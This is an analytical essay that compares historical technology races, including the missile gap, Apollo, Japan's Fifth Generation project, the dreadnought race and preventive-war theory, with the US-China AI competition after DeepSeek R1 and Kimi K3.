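John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that he saw no sign of one. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and for twice the capacity to produce the new Minuteman ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

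The missile gap does not explain all of these weapons. The Bulletin article says the mistaken "sprint" hastened the arrival of ICBMs, but Eisenhower had given Atlas, the first American ICBM, top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The false estimates more plausibly affected the size of the force. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that the Strategic Air Command pressed McNamara for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built. McNamara wanted to match the Soviet force and had to rely on estimates of it. He acknowledged in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

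The Sputnik scare led directly to some missile deployments. In December 1957 the United States offered its European allies medium-range missiles, and it later placed Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the ones in Turkey.

### The finish that Kennedy chose

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of being first to land a crew on the Moon, because the Soviets would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the ones they had. Kennedy chose a goal so distant that the Soviet lead hardly mattered, a strategy Chinese officials today might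 call "changing lanes to overtake".

In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had succeeded, and it landed the first astronauts on 20 July 1969. Apollo had cost about $25 billion by 1973, well over $200 billion in today's money. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked in 1966 at about 4.4 percent, and Apollo took more than half of that.

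NASA's funding was already shrinking before the Moon landing. It received about 2.3 percent of the federal budget in 1969 and less than 1 percent by 1975. In 1970 it cancelled three planned landings, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Funding fell partly because NASA had finished building its launch sites and developing its rockets, but also because Congress and President Nixon saw little reason to keep paying for a race that the country had won.

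In a 2022 paper on emerging technologies, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart distinguishes competition for prestige from competition for security. A state may pursue a technology to win admiration, even if the technology does little to protect it. Apollo fits this description. In November 1962 Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted above all to beat the Soviets. At the United Nations in September 1963, he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon with them. A president would be very unlikely to propose jointly developing a weapon on which his country's survival depended.

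The Soviet Union did not approve its own programme to land on the Moon until August 1964, so for three years the Americans were racing a rival that had not clearly entered. As with the German bomb, the Americans believed they were in a race before they had good evidence of one, but the consequences were milder. A country that overestimates its rival in a contest for prestige mostly wastes money, whereas the same mistake about missiles can leave both sides with larger arsenals and less time to think in a crisis.

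AI offers prestige too, and both governments clearly enjoy it when their companies' models top a ranking. But it also brings profits and military uses, so they would still have reasons to continue after a public victory. Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race* that milestones such as reaching orbit gave the space race "closure and public validation". AI has no agreed finish, so the White House, which promised in its Action Plan to repeat the space race victory, has no equivalent of the July 1969 Moon landing to aim for. The Apollo model would suit a narrower project with a result that outsiders could check, which might include some of the scientific challenges in the Genesis order.

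### DeepSeek's R1 as a "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had campaigned against California's AI safety bill, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026) report in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, repeated the label there within days. Brown notes in *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", though Trump also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

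On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Schumer feared that America was losing its lead, while shareholders feared that efficient models would need fewer chips, which would be bad for Nvidia but good for almost everyone who uses AI. The fall in Nvidia's shares was therefore poor evidence that the United States was in danger. By July the company was worth more than before the crash.

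R1 did show that a Chinese laboratory could closely follow a new kind of model. On many mathematics and programming tests, it performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. DeepSeek also published an account of its method. R1 surprised people who had dismissed Chinese developers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites an earlier prediction by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level.

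Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas DeepSeek's R1 matched something an American company had already done, so it didn't show that China was ahead. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a better precedent, because there too a follower reproduced the leader's achievement sooner than many people expected.

R1 also provided little evidence of what it costs to compete at the frontier. A widely repeated figure of less than $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier DeepSeek model on which the company built R1. The figure left out research, failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases.

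The evidence on export controls was just as ambiguous. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American limits and could legally sell to China until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, so its model could not show whether the tighter rules would work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites a claim by Alexandr Wang of Scale AI that DeepSeek also had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s, which it could not discuss because of the controls. Nobody has publicly proved this, and Wang's company was selling AI services to the Pentagon.

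DeepSeek's R1 was like Sputnik in that everyone could observe the achievement, but hardly any outsiders could measure the industrial capacity behind it. Outsiders knew more about R1 than Americans had known about the Soviet rocket, because they could run the model themselves. They still did not know how many chips DeepSeek had or how good its next model would be.

### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder studied how people interpreted R1 in the months after its release. They compared texts from the US government and Xinhua, China's state news agency, with discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and identified the dominant way of describing DeepSeek in each collection. They organised the comparison around three themes, each connecting a physical thing to a political story: sovereignty (chips), scale (data centres) and openness (the files containing a model's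 trained parameters).

The four groups interpreted the chips very differently:

- **US government:** the chips were a chokepoint that leaked. The House Select Committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt export controls, and asked whether restricted ones were reaching China through Singapore.
- **Xinhua:** the chips showed that a blockade had failed. One article claimed that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI.
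- **Reddit:** discussion centred on Nvidia's share price.
- **Zhihu:** engineers cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Xinhua also celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front, with America following. That was no more accurate than the American comparison with Sputnik. The Zhihu engineers came closest to describing DeepSeek's position, because they noticed both what it had achieved and what it still needed from an American company.

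Liu and Widder found that neither government changed course on scale. R1 apparently needed far less computing power than people had assumed, which might have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models strengthened the case for more energy and faster construction.

Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which talk of a race justifies spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Their clearest example is the export controls: Washington restricts chips, Nvidia makes weaker ones for China, a Chinese laboratory such as DeepSeek does well with them, and officials conclude that the controls must be tighter. The cycle is plausible, but comparing texts can't show that the language caused the policy. The officials may also be right, because leaky controls may need tightening. Still, supporters of the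 controls should worry that they would probably have taken a failure by DeepSeek as proof that the controls worked. Officials should use Neustadt and May's "Alexander's question" and decide in advance what result would persuade them that the policy was failing.

The study covers people who chose to write about DeepSeek on two websites, so it does not measure public opinion in either country. Liu and Widder also go too far when they deny that the commentary describes a real race, because American and Chinese companies do compete for customers, engineers and chips. Their comparison does show that R1 did not settle any of the arguments about that competition, since people on opposite sides used it as evidence.

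### The label after DeepSeek

Siskind described a Chinese model as today's Sputnik two weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system in the world and said it came close to Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). K3 ranked first in one public comparison of models for writing website code, ahead of Claude Fable 5, though it still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed American regulation and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Sacks had opposed such regulation before K3 existed, and the model's success did not depend on American rules.

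Investors reacted to Kimi K3 much as they had to DeepSeek's R1. According to TMTPost's *让马斯克紧张，Kimi K3震动华尔街*, Nvidia's shares fell more than 5 percent, US AI stocks lost about $470 billion in three days, and JPMorgan called the episode "DeepSeek 2.0" in a note to clients. Liu (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post*'s *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

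DeepSeek had itself become the precedent, at least on Wall Street. It is a better comparison than Sputnik in some ways, because both cases involve a Chinese company, a downloadable model and a fall in chip shares. It should also have been reassuring, since Nvidia recovered from the first shock within months. Calling one Chinese model after another a "Sputnik" tells readers little about any of them. There was only one first satellite, and a series of good models from a capable competitor suggests a steady contest more than repeated surprises.

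### Estimating a rival without a Corona

Of the three episodes, the missile gap most resembles the AI debate, because it depended on estimates of what a secretive rival had and wanted. Missile estimates were easier to check in one respect, because satellites could photograph the large launch sites that ICBMs needed. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show which chips are inside, how capable an unreleased model is or whether its developers are trying to build AGI. Outsiders can test published models, which gives them more evidence than Soviet secrecy allowed, but a company may keep its best system private. It is therefore at least as important with AI to distinguish what a rival could build from what it has decided to build, a distinction that readers of the early missile forecasts could easily miss.

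The estimates were still unreliable after Corona corrected them. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts in the 1960s made the opposite mistake by underestimating how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, more than the United States. Forecasters who expected Chinese models to stay far behind ChatGPT also underestimated a rival, so the missile gap does not justify assuming that every warning about China is exaggerated.

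## What do less cited technology contests suggest?

American officials seldom mention an earlier race in artificial intelligence itself. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, and the United States responded with a larger programme. Official texts on AI also contain little about the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, or about how steam power, electricity and computers spread through whole economies. The advice drawn from these cases differs from that drawn from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and it also varies from case to case.

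### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry named its programme the Fifth Generation Computer Project to suggest a break with all earlier computers. Its research institute, ICOT, committed to logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine draws conclusions from them. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* calls this kind of inference the "kernel function" of future computing. The engineers planned to run many inferences at once on machines with hundreds of processors.

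The plan frightened Americans. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found two AI software companies, warned in 1983 that losing the computer industry would be "a mortal economic wound", a phrase quoted in Mediagust's *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019). In June of that year, he told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. A group of American companies formed a research consortium in Texas. DARPA, the agency the Pentagon set up after Sputnik, began the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response to Japan. The initiative had a first-year budget of $50 million and, by Mediagust's account, had spent just over $1 billion by 1993, about two and a half times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.

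War on the Rocks describes the American plan as a pyramid, with better chips and computer designs at the bottom and AI at the top. DARPA also chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. The plan had specific targets, including a machine that understood 10,000 spoken words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

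Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after the government had spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. It built five models of its parallel machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. But a *New York Times* article that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and made little that Japanese computer companies wanted. The industry had moved to cheap general-purpose computers, which improved so fast that specialized logic machines lost their appeal. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

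The project's defenders point to its legacy. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and credits the project with advances in parallel processing, on which modern AI depends. That credit is generous, because the chips that train today's models descend from graphics processors, which companies developed largely for video games. The engineers it trained are a better argument. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project employed about 100 young engineers, and the *New York Times* thought it had trained hundreds or even thousands. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven) most admires the planning, in which leading experts gathered information from around the world, agreed on a view of the future and passed the plan to industry. But that consensus also committed Japan to an approach the market soon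 abandoned.

The American programme fell short too. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, quoted in *Strategic Computing Initiative*, write that its planners imagined a machine that could "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". By the late 1980s it was clear that the programme would not produce one, and a new head of DARPA's computing office cut funding. Some of the research lasted, including work at Carnegie Mellon University that developers of later driverless vehicles built on.

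In 1983 many Americans treated Japan's ambitious Fifth Generation computer plan as evidence of what Japan could do. The evidence about China today is much better, because anyone can test the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published, so the Fifth Generation is a poor reason to dismiss Chinese AI. It is more useful as a warning about committing to one technical approach. The *New York Times* observed that Japan's ability to stay the course, usually considered a great strength, had become a liability. Admirers of China's long-term planning might remember this, as might Americans who want a single national AGI programme. Today's approach to AI works and earns money, unlike the Fifth Generation's logic machines, but it may not still be the best one in ten years.

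### The battleship race between Britain and Germany

Britain laid down the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and completed her in December 1906. She had ten heavy guns, while the battleships Germany was laying down in 1905 had four, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. Steam turbines also made her faster than earlier battleships. Navies soon measured their strength in "dreadnoughts", a term that also came to cover battlecruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour.

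This was awkward for Britain, which had the most old battleships. Hansard's *Battleships (British and German)* records that Britain completed 27 battleships between 1899 and 1905, and Germany 14. All of them were now second-rate, and Germany could compete in the new type without first matching Britain's older fleet. Britain could hardly have prevented this by holding back. According to *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, Japan had already begun a battleship meant to carry only 12-inch guns, but could not get enough of them. The United States was also designing a ship of the new type. By moving first, Britain had one nearly three years before Germany did.

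The table shows how many dreadnoughts each country started. The British figures count ships by the date they were ordered or laid down, as given in Hansard (1912). The German figures are the yearly building programmes given by Brown (1989) in *The Surface Fleets of World War I*, except for 1905–06, when Germany's new ships were still pre-dreadnoughts.

| Year, April to March | Britain | Germany |
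|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 4 | 4 |

The British column leaves out two ships for Australia and New Zealand and stops at the end of February 1912. The first German figure includes the *Blücher*, a large cruiser with smaller guns.

Britain jumped to eight ships after a scare about German shipbuilding. In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that German shipyards had been promised contracts months early. It calculated that by the spring of 1912 Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, and possibly 21, while Britain expected to have 18. "We want eight and we won't wait" became a popular slogan. Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

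Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the Admiralty's leaders believed their warnings about German shipbuilding, though historians have often suspected them of inventing the danger to get more money. It also shows that the early German contracts were real, but that the Admiralty wrongly assumed ships begun early would be finished early. British officers had toured Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories, but they knew little about the German navy's slow procurement or the late deliveries of armour plate. The Admiralty did well to check a 1906 report that the German gunmaker Krupp was expanding, because it came from H. H. Mulliner, who managed an arms company that stood to profit from a bigger fleet. A senior officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and British naval attachés who visited Krupp saw the expansion for themselves.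 Officials could likewise seek independent confirmation of warnings from AI companies.

The extra ships had some value. According to Hansard's list, Britain had completed 15 dreadnoughts by the end of February 1912, and would have had 12 without any of the eight. That would still have been more than Germany's ten, but Britain relied on imported food and had good reason to want a wider margin.

The Anglo-German naval race eased without a treaty, and money did more than diplomacy to slow it. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin in February 1912, but Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, and Britain wanted Germany to build less. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) calls the contest "decided almost as soon as it started", because Britain raised taxes to pay for its ships, while Germany found tax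 rises politically much harder and faced domestic critics who wanted to put the army first. Germany's programme fell to two large ships in 1912–13. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction, to Germany's 26.

Winning was expensive for Britain, whose naval spending rose from £31.25 million in 1907–08 to £52.8 million in 1913–14, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. Brown adds that big ships took so much of the money that little was left for minesweeping and for protecting merchant ships, which German submarines later attacked with great success. The rivalry also continued after the race ended. 1914-1918-online concludes that it did not cause the decision for war in 1914 but left the two countries hostile and made diplomacy harder.

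The most useful lesson for AI is that Britain's shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue kept their value after 1906, while its old battleships lost much of theirs. A new kind of AI model can also make earlier ones look obsolete, as reasoning models did in 2024. A country with plenty of chips, electricity and engineers can usually build the new kind too, so it has less to fear from losing first place for a few months. The minesweepers are a warning against spending everything on whatever is easiest to count, which in AI might mean pursuing test scores at the expense of security. The comparison is weaker on speed and copying. A dreadnought took two or three years to build, and rivals could watch the work. It also couldn't be stolen by copying a file, as an AI model can.

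### Who gains when a technology spreads?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies technologies that, unlike battleships, are useful almost everywhere. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise more by using a general-purpose technology widely than by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, as leading-sector theory holds. In this account, wide use depends on having many engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses. Spreading it takes decades, because companies have to reorganise their work and schools have to teach new skills before productivity rises much.

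Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarise the historical cases:

- **Britain in the first industrial revolution.** Britain trained many mechanics and engineers, some of them at evening lectures, and they spread machinery across many industries.
- **The United States in the second.** Germany had outstanding chemists and led the chemical industry. American firms pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and by applying basic chemical processes widely.
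- **Japan and the United States in the third.** Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy, helped by the growth of computer science degrees.

Japan is the most important case, because the two theories make opposite predictions about it. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that in the 1980s many in the American policy establishment feared Japan's lead in electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's top economic power. If leading sectors decided such contests, it should have. Instead, Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, while American productivity rose as businesses learned to use computers.

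One of the reviewers, David Kang, doubts that Japan was likely to catch up. He argues that it had too few people and that later governments avoided the reforms its economy needed. China has four times America's population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than Kang allows. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level. China's economy is now about 65 percent of the size of America's. These figures show that the Japanese challenge was serious, but they don't show that slow adoption of computers ended it. Japan also had a crash in share and land prices, struggling banks and an ageing population, and a single case can't separate these causes.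 Ding has other evidence, including a statistical comparison of how computers spread in a larger group of countries.

Daniel Drezner raises the more practical problem that people may recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed the economy. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as patents in many fields that mention the same technology. Drezner also points out that if power shifts begin decades before anyone notices them, few politicians will have much reason to act. Ding replies that they can at least avoid self-defeating policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would become American AI engineers.

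#### Applying the theory to AI

Ding judges that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has more software engineers and its businesses have adopted earlier digital technology more widely. Others agree that adoption matters but disagree about who is ahead. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five races and think America is weakest in those other than the race to build the best model. Froman reports a Chinese government estimate that more than 60 percent of the country's large manufacturers would be using AI in production in some form by the end of 2025. "Some form" could mean very little, and a ministry has reason to report success. Still, they may both be right, since Ding looks mainly at software and offices and Froman mainly at factories.

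Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, raise the hardest question for Ding. They ask whether AI is a special case, because it can replace workers quickly and its own "self-replication" might drive its spread. If AI becomes capable of recursive self-improvement, being first could be a much bigger advantage than it was with electricity, since an electric motor could not design a better motor.

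Such AI would also weaken the link between power and education. In Ding's cases, adoption was slow largely because people with the right skills were scarce. A factory that could rent an AI engineer by the hour would need a local college less. This would help every country with access to the model, including followers, so a lot would depend on whom the inventor allowed to use it. The makers of steam engines and machine tools had to sell them to get rich, but a company with an AI that could do profitable research might keep it for its own use, and a government might order it to do so.

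Even then, the inventor would need more than the model. Somebody would still have to build power stations and factories, test medicines on patients and persuade armies to trust new systems. Froman asks what could happen during a six-month lead that would put the winner in a completely different position. If AI keeps improving gradually, probably not much could happen, and Ding's history is a good guide. If automated research is fast enough and rivals can't copy the results, quite a lot could happen, and the industrial revolutions offer little guidance because nothing like it happened in them.

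### How the precedent changes the advice

A government that took each precedent as its model for AI would do very different things.

| Precedent | Secrecy | Spending | Education | Trade | Value of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Hide the work | One crash programme | Recruit top specialists | Deny rivals key materials | Very high, but brief |
| Apollo | Show the work to the world | One costly goal with a deadline | Train scientists and engineers | Little guidance | High, mostly for prestige |
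| Fifth Generation | Publish, since nobody knows what will work | Several technical approaches | Train researchers who can change direction | Watch what customers buy | Low while the technology is immature |
| Dreadnought race | Guard designs, but let rivals see your strength | Outbuild the rival for as long as taxes allow | Keep skilled industrial workers | Protect supply routes | Useful, but industrial capacity matters more |
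| Spread of electricity and computers | Share methods widely | Adoption and infrastructure | Train very many ordinary engineers | Stay open to foreign ideas and students | Low, unless AI speeds up its own development |

Some of this advice is compatible. A country could guard its best models against theft and still train millions of people to use weaker ones. The choice is harder when a measure helps one goal but hurts another. Excluding Chinese researchers makes sense if the main danger is that secrets will leak, but it is harmful if the main shortage is of engineers.

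### Chosen for its fit or for its conclusion?

Since different precedents point to different policies, people who already know what they want can usually find one that supports it. A reader can check for this by swapping the precedent and seeing whether the advice changes. Michael Kuiken, for example, invoked both Apollo and the Manhattan Project in defence of the USCC's AGI programme, and his advice was the same with either.

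Another useful test is whether someone addresses the parts of the history that don't suit their argument. The dreadnought race can support either side of an argument about AI spending. A hawk can say that Britain outbuilt Germany and kept command of the sea, and a dove can say that the race damaged relations before the First World War. Both are right about the history. Someone who is reasoning from the precedent, rather than using it for rhetorical effect, will mention both points and explain which applies to AI and why.

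Fame also biases the choice of analogies. People remember contests that ended with an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, and forget one that ended with free software. Anyone who draws only on famous races will therefore overestimate how often a race has a winner and how much the winner gains.

The best way to test this reasoning is to apply it to an old case whose outcome is known. "A determined rival has a national plan, so we must match it" would have been poor advice about Japan's logic machines in 1983, but much better advice about the Soviet bomb programme in 1946. Someone who makes this argument about China should be able to say what makes the present case more like 1946, such as working models, growing sales or a large supply of chips. If they can't, the precedent gives no extra support to the claim that China is a threat.

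Ding's theory does fairly well by these standards because it covers Japan, where the competing theory's clear prediction failed. But Ding knew how the Japanese challenge ended before writing about it, and there are only three industrial revolutions to study. The forecast that America will spread AI more widely than China is a fairer test, since Ding made it before anyone could know the result.

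## When does a closing window make early action rational, and what have states done?

Even a well-chosen precedent cannot show how much time is left. Most research on the claim that a state must act before its advantage disappears is about war. Political scientists have worked out when an expected decline gives a government good reason to fight. Historians have studied governments in that position, most of which did not fight, though some that did were ruined.

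### Windows, real and imagined

In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that war is more likely when the relative power of states changes sharply. A window may open over decades, as one economy outgrows another, or within days, as one army mobilises faster than its enemy. It may also depend on allies who are available only briefly.

Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, distinguishes windows from first-move advantages. When striking first brings an advantage, both sides want to do it. A window gives only the declining state a motive for early war, because the rising state does better by waiting. People who talk about AI often combine the two ideas. "The first to reach AGI wins" describes a first-move advantage, which would tempt both countries to hurry. "America's lead is shrinking" describes a window, which by itself would give China good reason to wait.

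Windows can do harm even when nobody decides to attack. A declining government takes more risks in diplomacy, because war now seems less bad than war later, and it distrusts any agreement that its rival could break once stronger. A rising government hides its grievances to avoid provoking an attack. Governments also rush their decisions. The United States went to war with Britain in 1812 partly because the British were busy fighting Napoleon. Britain was then about to concede the main American demand. In the Cuban missile crisis, most American policymakers favoured an air strike for the first three days. On the fourth day, they worked out the naval quarantine that Kennedy chose.

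The size of a window depends on how far the balance will shift and on how easily a military advantage turns into conquest. Suppose one state goes from having half its rival's forces to having twice its rival's forces. If an attacker needs only a small superiority to win, the window is large. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, there is no window, because neither state could conquer the other before or after the change. Likewise, losing a six-month lead in AI is serious only if six months is enough time to do something important.

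Van Evera concludes that large windows are rare but that governments often imagine them. His lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), describe windows as "common in perception, rare in reality". In his book he judges that preventive war benefited Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. His much longer list of failures includes France in 1792 and 1870, the Confederacy in 1861, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

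Judging these decisions by their results mixes up two different mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to stop weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had, so the shift in power that American leaders feared was not coming. Japan's leaders in 1941 were right that their position was getting worse, since an American embargo was running down their oil, but wrong to think that war with the United States would improve it. A government that believes its window is closing therefore has to check both whether it is really declining and whether acting now would help.

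### Fearon's condition for preventive war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to settle on terms close to the expected outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to do this. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot make a binding promise about how it will behave once it is stronger.

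In his model, a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide a stake worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, A demands a share, x, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and rises to p₂ in every later one. The winner keeps the whole stake permanently, and fighting reduces B's payoff by c. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1, so a stake worth 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

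Fearon works backwards from the second period:

1. Once A has risen, B can expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c from a war. A demands the largest share that B will accept rather than fight, which is x₂ = p₂ + c(1 − δ).
2. In the first period, the best offer A can make is to let B have everything, so x₁ = 0. B then receives 1 at once and 1 − x₂ in each later period, a total of 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ).
3. If B fights at once instead, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.
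4. B fights if the amount in step 3 is larger than the amount in step 2. Replacing x₂ with its value from step 1, multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and simplifying gives the condition:

**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

The left side measures how fast B is declining, and the right side reflects the cost of war. The table shows two cases with δ = 0.9 and c = 2, so the whole stake is worth 10 and fighting costs B a fifth of it.

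| | Large rise | Small rise |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning, now and later | 0.3, then 0.6 | 0.3, then 0.32 |
| δp₂ − p₁ | 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.288 − 0.30 = −0.012 |
| c(1 − δ)² | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| What B expects from war now | 5 | 5 |
| The most B can get from peace | 2.8 | 5.32 |
| Result | War | Peace |

With these numbers, B fights if A's later chance of winning is above about 0.36, so a rise of six percentage points is enough. War happens so easily because the damage it does is small compared with the stake. In the large-rise case, B would prefer peace only if war did it more than 6 units of damage, or three-fifths of the stake. (The formula stops working at 4, because beyond that A can demand the whole stake after its rise.) The damage from a nuclear war could easily exceed 6, which is a good reason for a declining state to live with a nuclear-armed rival.

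#### Why the two sides cannot make a deal

Suppose war would also cost A 2. In the large-rise case, A could expect only 1 from fighting in the first period. A permanent split that gave B 60 percent and A 40 percent would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, so both would be better off than at war. But in the second period A could demand 80 percent, and B would do no better by fighting. A may sincerely promise to keep the 60–40 split, but B knows that A will later have both the power and a reason to break that promise.

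A cannot buy B off in advance either. B would need 3.2 in the first period to make up for its poor prospects, but only 1 is available. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same problem in several kinds of dispute. A slower shift is less dangerous because the rising state can spread its concessions over many periods.

In this model both states know each other's strength and motives, so the problem differs from a security dilemma that starts with suspicion, and reassurance about intentions would not solve it. B may not even expect A to attack. Fearon argues that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept. He adds that the rising state could avoid war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take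 some too.

#### What changes when the forecast is uncertain

Governments never know p₂. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning will either double from 0.3 to 0.6 or stay the same. If B cares only about the average result, it will fight whenever it thinks the doubling is more than about 19 percent likely. So doubt about the forecast is not enough to prevent war if this really is B's last chance and war does this little damage.

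Doubt is a much better reason to wait if B can learn more in the meantime. When the shift is several years away, B can accept a peaceful settlement now, watch what A does, and fight later if it must. A government in that position should spend heavily on intelligence. It should also check whether its forecasts tend to err in one direction, as American forecasts did during the missile gap. If B overestimates p₂, following the formula will lead it into wars it should not fight.

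### Germany's fear of Russia

Russia planned to complete a major expansion of its army by 1917. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, and their war plan depended on defeating France before Russia finished mobilising. A larger Russian army with better railways could ruin that plan. According to a Saxon envoy, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in July 1914 that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now".

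The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was less eager. He was willing to back an Austrian attack on Serbia even if it led to a wider war, because he thought such a war was "better now than in one or two years' time". Early in 1918 he admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Van Evera treats this as a case in which a window led a leader to risk war, though it was too small to make him want one.

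Fearon uses the case to illustrate his model. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would support Slavic nationalism in the Balkans until Austria-Hungary fell apart. Russia could have promised not to do this, but nobody could have enforced the promise after 1917. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria have its way.

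The closing window also cut diplomacy short. By 29 July the British government and the Kaiser had endorsed a plan for Austria to stop at Belgrade. The next day Moltke opposed further talks, arguing that if they failed, Germany would enter the war in the worst possible conditions.

Bismarck, who was chancellor until 1890, called preventive war "suicide for fear of death". The Germans were right that Russia was growing and that their own position was declining, but they lost the First World War and the German Empire collapsed.

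### The shrinking American nuclear lead

When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States lost its monopoly but kept a large lead. Many officials expected the lead to matter less as the Soviet stockpile grew, even if the United States always had more bombs. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called his study of this period *A "Wasting Asset"*.

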